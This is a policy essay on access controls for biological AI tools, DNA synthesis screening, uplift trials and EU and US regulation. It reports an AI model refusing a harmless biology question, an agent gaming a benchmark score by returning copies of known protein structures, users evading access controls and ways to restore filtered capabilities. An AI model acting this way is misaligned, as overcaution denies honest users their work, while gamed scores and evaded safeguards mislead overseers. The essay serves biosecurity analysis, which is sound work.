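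Advocates of openness conclude that closing the model puts the barrier in the wrong place. IFP knows of no case of anyone building a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, and argues that an attacker doesn't need AI to evade screening while so few suppliers screen.

The argument for open release is strongest for narrow tools that need an expert user. It is weaker for general-purpose models that can also explain the laboratory work, and weakens further as they improve. Lack of skill has been a good safeguard because the techniques took years to learn, but nobody can be sure how long that will last. Even so, someone who thinks the laboratory work is the hard part has good reason to apply safeguards to that work.

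### Screening the DNA instead

Many scientists who release their models openly would rather check people when they buy DNA than restrict access to the models. In March 2024 a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In June 2026 one of them, the Nobel laureate David Baker, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman and others in asking the US Congress to make screening compulsory.

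GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints a letter whose signatories disagree about AI policy but say that supporting screening doesn't require a particular view of AI. They also want suppliers to keep records of what they sell, so that investigators can trace threats that screening missed.

Open-source developers have reason to favor screening because most people who use a biological model never make anything dangerous, and screening doesn't affect them until they place an order. It is also fairly cheap. Free software can already check sequences, and IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. IFP also reports an estimate that society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on compulsory screening in Britain. Most of that gain would come from preventing pandemics,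 so the figure depends on how likely one thinks pandemics are.

DNA screening only recently became an enforceable condition of US research funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy to replace the 2024 framework, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

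Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance, but now the US agency NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems. New benchtop machines must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

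The policy exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, just as the current administration replaced the previous one. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

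Other governments are moving in the same direction. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, that would require screening by law. Britain has had guidance since 2024, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening just to keep their American customers. For example, IFP spoke to a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

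Biosecurity specialists welcomed the US policy but doubt that it is enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what three of them told *Science*. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though some of its terms are vague. Drew Endy worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

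IFP modelled how an attacker would fare as more DNA suppliers screened, and found that screening had almost no benefit when only a few did it. The benefit rose quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screened, and IFP recommends aiming for 80%. Its model assumes that attackers can't easily tell which suppliers screen. About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, so US law alone won't reach the 80% target.

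Screening systems are also better at recognising sequences than at judging people. Edward You, who worked for the FBI on the original 2010 US screening guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that he and his colleagues did much less about customers' intentions than about what customers ordered. He would now bring in people who understand logistics and customer-supplier relationships.

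Even funders of DNA screening have become more cautious about it. Sentinel Bio, one such funder, regards IFP's June report as its own strategy for DNA security. Five months later, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of recent technical advances, much current screening needs further fixes and can't be relied on alone. They remain optimistic, but they accept that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. This is awkward for anyone who wants to keep models open and rely on screening, because screening is getting harder partly as a result of better AI.

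Compulsory screening also requires deciding whom to trust. A new laboratory without a website may find it just as hard to prove its legitimacy to a DNA company as to a model's host.

### What existing controls have cost

Biologists have years of experience with restricted data, mostly from human genetics. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) control much of this data. They can be slow, as Bloomfield and colleagues complain, and some of their refusals have been controversial. In 2022 James Lee, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said publicly that NIH had denied researchers access to some data on intelligence and education because it considered research on their genetics stigmatising. NIH has duties to the people who gave their DNA, some of whom consented only to certain uses. But Lee objected that NIH had judged his subject, when nobody had suggested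 that he would leak the data. A biosecurity committee could face similar pressure to refuse research that is merely unpopular.

Anyone who registers for the influenza database GISAID must agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences and not to pass the sequences on. In 2021 hundreds of scientists asked their colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, partly because GISAID's terms made it difficult to publish the data behind an analysis. Some scientists in Africa and other poorer regions defended GISAID. Its moderate restrictions made them willing to share, because they feared that with unrestricted sharing, richer laboratories would publish first and take the credit.

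Two years later, an international team analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early Covid-19 cases, which Chinese scientists had posted on GISAID. GISAID accused the team of breaking its terms, which the team denied, and suspended their access. GISAID had written the rules, investigated the complaint and imposed the penalty, while people around the world were waiting to learn more about the pandemic's origin.

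In 2026 NIH asked for comments on a draft policy that would expand controlled access to cover 11 types of human data, including ordinary health data such as height and weight. FABBS, a federation of scientific societies for the behavioural and brain sciences, replied that the draft was too broad because it treats all 11 types alike and does not distinguish between records with and without names. FABBS blames NIH's decision to base the policy on national security rules for large, sensitive datasets, and says few NIH-funded studies produce data that risky.

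FABBS also expects poorer institutions to suffer most. Existing data repositories couldn't handle the extra studies, and only well-funded universities could easily pay for better security. A smaller university might then be unable to receive data from a richer one. FABBS doesn't oppose controls, but asks NIH for tiers based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

A badly drafted law can also do damage. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. According to Epstein and colleagues, the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an innocent order might help someone commit a serious felony.

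### Who gets shut out

Vetting tends to favour established institutions over new ones. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, and they cannot apply to a scheme that approves only organisations.

Access can depend more on where scientists are based than on what they have done. Since April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled-access data. Scientists elsewhere in the Global South may qualify in principle, but struggle to meet security requirements written for American universities. Researchers in Ghana, Egypt and Brazil were among those who endorsed the AlphaFold 3 letter. Without an open release, they had no way to use the model on a large scale.

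Researchers who fear funding cuts or intimidation may not apply for access, because they would have to describe their interests in writing to a stranger, who may have to share that information with a government. A host that counts only refusals will miss these researchers.

### Ten malicious applicants among 100,000

Even an accurate check can refuse far more honest people than dishonest ones, because honest people are much more common.

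Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a collection of biological models, and 10 of them intend harm. The host's check correctly refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 malicious applicants refused
- 99,990 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000 legitimate applicants refused

Only about one in 557 refused applicants is malicious, and the check still lets one malicious applicant in. The other refused applicants are ordinary scientists, so a reviewer who looked through the rejections might reasonably start to doubt the check.

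Wrongful refusals can also fall mostly on applicants from unfamiliar institutions without changing the average. Suppose 90,000 applicants come from well-known institutions and the check wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 1,800 people. The other 10,000 come from institutions the host has never heard of, and the check wrongly refuses 32% of them, or 3,200 people. The total is still 5,000 and the average is still 5%.

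Tiers help because most people don't need high-risk tools. Suppose 90,000 applicants want only low-risk tools, which the host opens to everyone. The other 10,000, including all 10 malicious ones, want high-risk tools. The check still stops 9 of the 10 but now wrongly refuses only about 500 people.

Next, the host lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer reinstates 80% of the legitimate applicants who appeal, but also mistakenly approves one of the nine malicious ones. If everyone appeals, about 100 legitimate applicants remain shut out. If only half of the legitimate applicants appeal, about 300 do.

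| System | Malicious applicants stopped | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check for everybody | 9 of 10 | About 5,000 |
| Check for high-risk tools only | 9 of 10 | About 500 |
| The same, with appeals by everyone refused | 8 of 10 | About 100 |
| The same, if half the legitimate applicants appeal | 8 of 10 | About 300 |

Tiers also make appeals affordable. At two hours each, reviewing 509 refusals would take about 1,000 hours, while reviewing 5,009 would take about 10,000.

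The gains depend on sorting the tools correctly. If three of the ten malicious applicants could do what they wanted with a tool in the open tier, they would never go through the check, which would stop about six of the other seven. Appeals also add some risk, because they let a person reconsider honest mistakes, but a malicious applicant could deceive that person.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on more than the arithmetic. If one of those ten people could start a pandemic, inconveniencing 5,000 scientists might be justified. It wouldn't be if the people refused could easily get the same capability elsewhere, so the check is worthwhile only if restrictions actually reduce what an attacker can do.

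### Hosted access can reach more people

Supporters of managed access think critics overestimate how many people a free download helps, since many biologists couldn't run the model themselves. From the start, people with no background in computing could use AlphaFold 3's website for noncommercial work. Even Dunbrack agreed that a cell biologist interested in one protein interaction could submit a few jobs and get results.

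His complaint was about people like himself, who develop new methods and need to run thousands of predictions. DeepMind soon doubled the daily limit to 20, but that was still far too low for them. A host could raise the limit for such users, but they could still run only the kinds of input and experiment the host allowed. For example, AlQuraishi couldn't have retrained AlphaFold 2 on helices through such a website.

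A developer can host a low-risk model on a website that anyone can use without vetting, so a student with an old laptop and an internet connection gets the same model as a professor. But the student's access lasts only as long as somebody pays for the computers, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after its developer loses interest.

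## Do restrictions keep dangerous capabilities out of reach?

Restricting a model reduces what an attacker can do only if the model would help them do more than they could with the internet alone, and if the restriction keeps that help from them. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2025, but they know much more about general-purpose models than about biological AI tools.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

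The first studies of added risk tested planning on paper. Chan and colleagues describe two of them. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a slight and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Those models are long out of date. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that kind of knowledge to get results in a laboratory.

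The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence and used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

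The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial this size could reliably detect only a rise from about 7% to more than 20%, roughly a tripling.

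There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

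Many people took the result as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation for some of the failures. With colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND, the three reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which implied a 21% success rate for the manual part. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to as much as 41%.

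The models had often given the other participants bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial with current models might therefore find a larger effect. But more than half of the 29 people who had everything right on paper still failed in the lab. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% success rate suggests.

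### What newer general-purpose models add

The benefit is clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The sample was small. Ten people without a science background took written tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience typically did one longer task each.

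The models have continued to improve on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model's score at about 61% on a virology test where experts average 21.6%. The leading model scored 43.8% when the test was new. SecureBio measured the 61% score with OpenAI's biology classifiers off and counted only the questions the model answered, so an ordinary user would get less help. Across its tests, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump in biological ability.

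The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that AI models are giving stronger answers to biology questions, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). But the models it tested still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

OpenAI and Anthropic act as if the added risk is real, since both put extra biology safeguards on their strongest public models. Their tests are moving closer to laboratory work but still run on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes one in which the model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulation can't show whether a beginner would contaminate the cells.

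How much lab inexperience limits misuse is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on it as a barrier, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The 2025 trial is some evidence against this view, since nearly a third of the AI group never managed to grow cells reliably, a basic skill, in eight weeks with good equipment. However, an attacker might have more time.

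Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues think users with some university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. They cite a system of language-model agents that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully in experiments. In other experiments, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly, so machines may take over part of the manual work.

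Experts see more risk than trials have shown. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons or will do so within two to three years.

### What biological AI tools add

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent trial for biological AI tools that compares how far trained biologists get towards a difficult biological goal with and without the tools. The evidence is mostly about what they can design.

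The most striking example is the set of 16 working bacterial viruses that researchers made with Evo 2 and its predecessor. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) thinks people have read too much into this result. The post compares the work to training a chatbot on thousands of poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the opening lines, then announcing that it can write poetry. Eukaryote would still like this kind of research to stop. Chan and colleagues also cite research that found the viable genomes were close relatives of known ones, but they are not fully reassured, because a small change can matter.

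A design tool is most useful to someone who can already make and test its designs. If biological AI tools add to the risk now, they probably do so mainly by helping skilled people with laboratories, who are also the most likely to pass identity and affiliation checks. No trial has yet measured how much unskilled people can do when a general-purpose model operates the tools for them.

### Training without viral data

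Data exclusion is the usual safeguard for biological AI tools whose developers want to release the weights. For the open version of ESM3, the developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data. This made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed its performance on other proteins.

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. The model did poorly on those viruses, but nobody trained a version on the full data, including those genomes, so it is impossible to say how much of the weakness came from the exclusion.

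In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), AISI measured the effect of removing viral data by training models from scratch with and without it. The models used the design of ESM-2, an earlier relative of ESM3, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The narrowest of the four filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the training entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

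They then gave the models three kinds of test, on viral and non-viral proteins separately.

The models are trained to fill in missing amino acids. At 650 million parameters, the model trained under the broadest filter gave the correct amino acid in a viral protein about 15% less probability (geometric mean) than the unfiltered model did. The narrowest filter caused a drop of about 10%, so the broadest filter removed 42 times as much data but had only about 1.6 times the effect. On non-viral proteins, the change was under 1%.

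**Predicting the effects of mutations.** The researchers compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Data exclusion lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the largest model and 0.068 in the next largest. They found no significant effect in the three smaller models.

On the task of predicting which parts of a protein touch, the largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and rose slightly for other proteins.

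The exclusion had more effect as the models got bigger. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations improved by 0.196, while the filtered model's improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. A developer could therefore build a larger and better model without most of the improvement on viruses, which is what this kind of safeguard should achieve.

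However, most of the loss in predicting mutations came from a single family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. For the other families, the loss was small or too uncertain to establish. An average over all viruses can therefore make the safeguard look more reliable than it would be for a particular pathogen.

Further training can restore much of the capability lost by excluding data at modest cost, although the cost rises with model size. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that data exclusion isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control access to the model or the data.

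The researchers trained each model only once and studied a single design, which was already fairly weak on viral proteins. They also stopped training earlier than the makers of ESM-2 did, which probably made the effect of exclusion look smaller. The tests measure general skill with viral proteins, most of which has nothing to do with causing harm, and there is no accepted method for converting a lower score into a reduction in risk.

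Data exclusion has shown similar strengths in general-purpose models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about weapons of mass destruction from a model's training data. The model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, and it kept its useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the method in open-weight language models, where it withstood far more tampering than safeguards added after training. But a language model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, so exclusion hinders an attacker less if they already have the right documents.

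### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Developers can instead withhold a tool's code and weights, but many who do so still publish a paper describing how it works. Rebuilding a model from a paper used to take a team of specialists. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents can now do it. The study used three tools for designing molecules or proteins: a commercial one whose code isn't public, the widely used ProteinMPNN, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, suitable training data and either the full paper or only its abstract.

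All four agents roughly matched the commercial tool on the one function tested. Claude Opus 5 had the best result on ProteinMPNN, at 112.5% of the original's score, probably because it focused on that score rather than because it built a better tool. On average, attempts cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

None of the agents clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 105%, but it had returned copies of known protein structures instead of building a model that could design new ones. SecureBio later reported scores of 78% to 107% across these tasks for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards. Because GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores were misleading, it would be wise to check how GPT-6.2 Astra got its scores.

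This is a small test of narrow functions, and the agents may have remembered published code, particularly for ProteinMPNN. They also had the training data, which an outsider might not have. Even so, the test weakens the case for relying on code secrecy when the method and the data are public. Muthupandiyan and colleagues see their results as a reason to look further at controls on data.

Two of the four agents were open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused the task, so its safeguards worked, but anyone it refused could have switched to a model that completed the task.

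### Prevention, delay and detection

People who argue about whether restrictions "work" often mean different things. A restriction might prevent someone from ever getting a capability, or only delay them until another developer releases something similar the next year. It might also help a host detect suspicious users and report them to the police. Delay helps if defenders use the time, for example to improve DNA screening or stock vaccines. Even when prevention fails, detection helps if someone sees the warning early enough to act.

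The strongest evidence for hosted models concerns detection. Anthropic could block users it suspected of possible bioweapons research only because it could see their requests. Bettelheim and Owens report that it stopped five such cases between December and August, two of which involved making dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The company thinks these cases reveal serious dual-use research linked to hostile states, whose researchers "routinely evade our access controls". It doesn't take the cases as a sign that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible.

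That is also an admission that the controls hadn't kept those users out. We can't tell from five detected cases how many a host missed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often its monitoring catches a known test case.

Hosts can also repair a model's safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused one type of hazardous request that previous models had always refused. Before the public release, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all of these requests. Every version with full safeguards had also refused them all.

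A refusal prevents little if a free model gives a similar answer. Maiwald and colleagues warn that open-weight models may continue to spread leading models' dual-use abilities within a few months. The gap may sometimes be shorter for general knowledge. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist asked several models a harmless question about preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. The biologist gave two open-weight models 85% for their answers and the older Opus 5, which did answer, 75%. One question marked by the person who wrote it proves very little, but in this case the restriction wasted an honest user's time without keeping anything out of reach. Hosting probably delays access longer for abilities that open models don't yet have.

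The evidence suggests that data controls would delay access to dangerous capabilities. The delay would probably be longest for scarce experimental results, perhaps years if the experiments are hard to repeat. In the AISI study, models didn't become good at a virus family by learning about other families, so data on a particular family does seem to matter. That supports the idea behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, but no one has operated such a system for pathogen data or tested whether access logs would reveal misuse.

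Restrictions are least effective for open-weight models, whether the aim is to deter, prevent or detect misuse. Leaving out training data makes a model less capable at release and may deter people who lack the skill or patience to modify it. It doesn't reliably prevent a competent group from restoring the capability, and the developer can't tell when that happens. Most of the tools that RAND's assessors considered most concerning are already fully open, so access controls can now do little to prevent or detect their misuse. The remaining options are to restrict their successors and to screen DNA orders.

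### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

The most useful experiment would be a larger version of the 2025 trial, with current models and equally harmless tasks. It would need three groups, the first with access to only the internet. The second would also have every publicly available AI model, including open-weight models and hosted ones with their normal safeguards. The third would have all of that plus the best models with their biology safeguards off.

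Comparing the first two groups would show how much AI already helps people despite restrictions. Comparing the second and third would show how much help the restrictions block, which is what both sides most need to know. If the third group did no better than the second, blocking so many scientists would be hard to justify. If it did much better, advocates of openness would have to accept that the safeguards keep important capabilities from the public, at least until open models catch up.

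Such a trial would have to be big. If about 7% of the first group completed the core tasks, the trial would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which means nearly 1,000 people in laboratories for two months. It could be smaller if it used a task that about half of people complete, since about 160 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 70%. Half the participants should have a biology degree, because the threat may come from people with that training, but the researchers would then need enough people to analyse each half separately.

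Biological AI tools need their own trial. Trained biologists could try to improve a harmless protein or gene-therapy virus, with one group using the best open tools, another using versions trained without the relevant data, and a third using older methods without AI. Laboratory tests would show whose designs worked. If the group without AI did almost as well as the group with the best tools, there would be little reason to restrict the tools.

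Neither trial would measure how well a host detects misuse. To test this, a host could let vetted testers open accounts and make harmless requests that follow the pattern of misuse, without telling the staff who monitor accounts. Catching 18 of 20 testers within a week would be a strong argument for hosting, but catching only two would do little to justify the privacy that users give up. The test should also count how many ordinary scientists the monitors flag by mistake.

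## Who should set the rules and run the systems

Any access restriction needs someone to write the criteria, review the applications and keep the records. Companies now do most of this for their own models. Scientific nonprofits, governments, and funders and journals could each take over part of the work, and any of these groups, including companies, could run a vulnerability database.

### Four possible operators

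| | Companies | Scientific nonprofits | Funders and journals | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Know their own models best | Strong on screening, but few staff | Know the scientists and their projects | Have secret threat information; technical staff vary |
| Independence | Judge their own products and customers | Nothing to sell, but depend on donors | May favour work they paid for or want to publish | No sales to protect, but politicians can interfere |
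| Money | Most | Little, often year to year | Large funders have it | Depends on budgets |
| Security | Strong at big firms | Varies | Rarely equipped for secrets | Strong at national laboratories |
| Legal power | Contracts | Contracts | Can withhold grants or publication | Can compel and punish |
| Trust abroad | Depends partly on the home government | Probably the best | Good for international funders | Often weak |

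Only the company that hosts a model can retrain its classifier or close an account within minutes, so it will run the daily controls no matter who writes the rules. But it is a poor judge of whether its own refusals are justified, because it may have commercial reasons for them.

A nonprofit can work from a neutral country, as IBBIS does in Geneva. The main weakness of nonprofits is a lack of money, as the SBRC's appeal to donors shows. They also can't force toolmakers to fix anything.

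Funders and journals have more influence over academic developers, who need grants and publications. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals run or support platforms for the tools they publish. Most journals currently require open data and tools, which works against managed access. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release and what to manage more carefully. Without any new law, a journal could accept managed access as a form of publication, as *Science* did for the Paraphrase Project. But neither funders nor journals have much influence over a company that pays for its own research and doesn't need to publish it.

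Foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by a US national laboratory because the US government could cut off their access. In 2026, after Anthropic released Fable to the public, US officials feared that users could get past its cybersecurity safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restriction but can reimpose it.

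Anthropic is a private company, though, so keeping the platform out of government control wouldn't have helped. A nonprofit abroad would be less exposed, but US export rules might still apply to an American model it hosted.

Experts who are independent of the companies are also scarce. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It also has a contract with the US government's testing centre, and SecureBio (2026) announced that it would help develop biological threat evaluations for the EU's AI Office. This overlap is not improper, since few groups can do the work, but it means that a regulator who wants a second opinion on a company's tests may end up asking the group that ran them.

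Dividing the work therefore seems best. Hosts can run the daily controls, while a nonprofit receives vulnerability reports and hears appeals from scientists whom a host has denied access. Funders can pay for the nonprofit. Governments would still have to deal with developers who don't want to take part.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI, and it deals with biological risk mainly through general-purpose models. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce biological risks. They must also test their models against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.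 Drafters of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the law reduces biological risk.

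Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. A host that found a flaw in its user checks before anyone exploited it wouldn't normally have to report it as an incident, so the Act's reporting duty can't replace a vulnerability database.

The Code of Practice explains how companies can meet their duties. It is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), states that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The Code also leaves a lot to judgement. For example, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means.

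The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts models under a free and open-source licence from its transparency section if they meet certain conditions. The Act withdraws this kind of exemption once a model poses systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open-weight model has the same duties as a company that hosts its model. Some of those duties, such as obeying a recall order, are much harder to carry out after the weights are released.

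It is unclear whether the Act's systemic-risk duties cover biological AI tools. *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (CMS, 2025) says that the Commission's guidelines may overlook biological models because they concentrate on models that generate language and other media. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous but argues that the makers of the protein model ESM3 and similar tools should have these duties. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold, so the presumption wouldn't apply. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to decide that ESM3 is a general-purpose model.

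The proposed EU Biotech Act could partly fill this gap. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe an advisory group that would monitor biological AI models throughout their use and warn EU institutions about any that might pose "biological systemic risk".

### Evaluating trusted access separately

GovAI's report, published in October 2026, makes nine recommendations in five priority areas. The first priority is to evaluate trusted access programmes in their own right. Companies mostly test the public model, and GovAI found that versions for vetted users receive less consistent attention.

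A regulator can learn almost nothing about a version like GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from testing the public model's refusals, because that version's safety depends heavily on which organisations OpenAI admits. A useful evaluation would measure how much the less restricted model helps a skilled user, how often reviewers approve a fictitious organisation, and how quickly OpenAI notices when a real organisation misuses the model.

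GovAI also wants companies to monitor biological risk after release, report how well their safeguards resist misuse, and say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. The last of its priorities is a standard format for reporting how much a model helps users with biology. Companies use different methods and comparison groups, so a regulator can't easily tell whose model is riskier. Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

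A standard format would help only if people also agreed on what counts as a good result. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found in June that there was no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from August, is about accidents. It proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, and would require proof of good biosafety from anyone who wants managed access to a high-risk model. The registry could reveal problems that the AI Act's incident reports miss. The access requirement is harder to judge because it would suit established laboratories, but hobbyists and poorly funded groups, who worry GovAI most, might use open models instead.

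### What the United States requires

No US federal law sets safety requirements for AI models, and none covers biosafety and biosecurity in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that the only rules with enforceable legal penalties cover a list of pathogens and toxins. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts research that would make certain dangerous agents, including ones designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as writing the design software, unless a country of concern or similar entity is involved. The new DNA screening policy applies to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to model developers.

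The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more ambitious but isn't binding. It recommended that the government test leading models for biological and other security risks, and that DNA suppliers share data to help them spot suspicious customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* supports a database for this but expects that Congress would have to fund it. For AI systems more broadly, the plan called for an information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, and for agencies to tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities. These measures could support a biological vulnerability channel, but the plan didn't create one.

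The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, is mainly responsible for the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to act on CAISI's findings.

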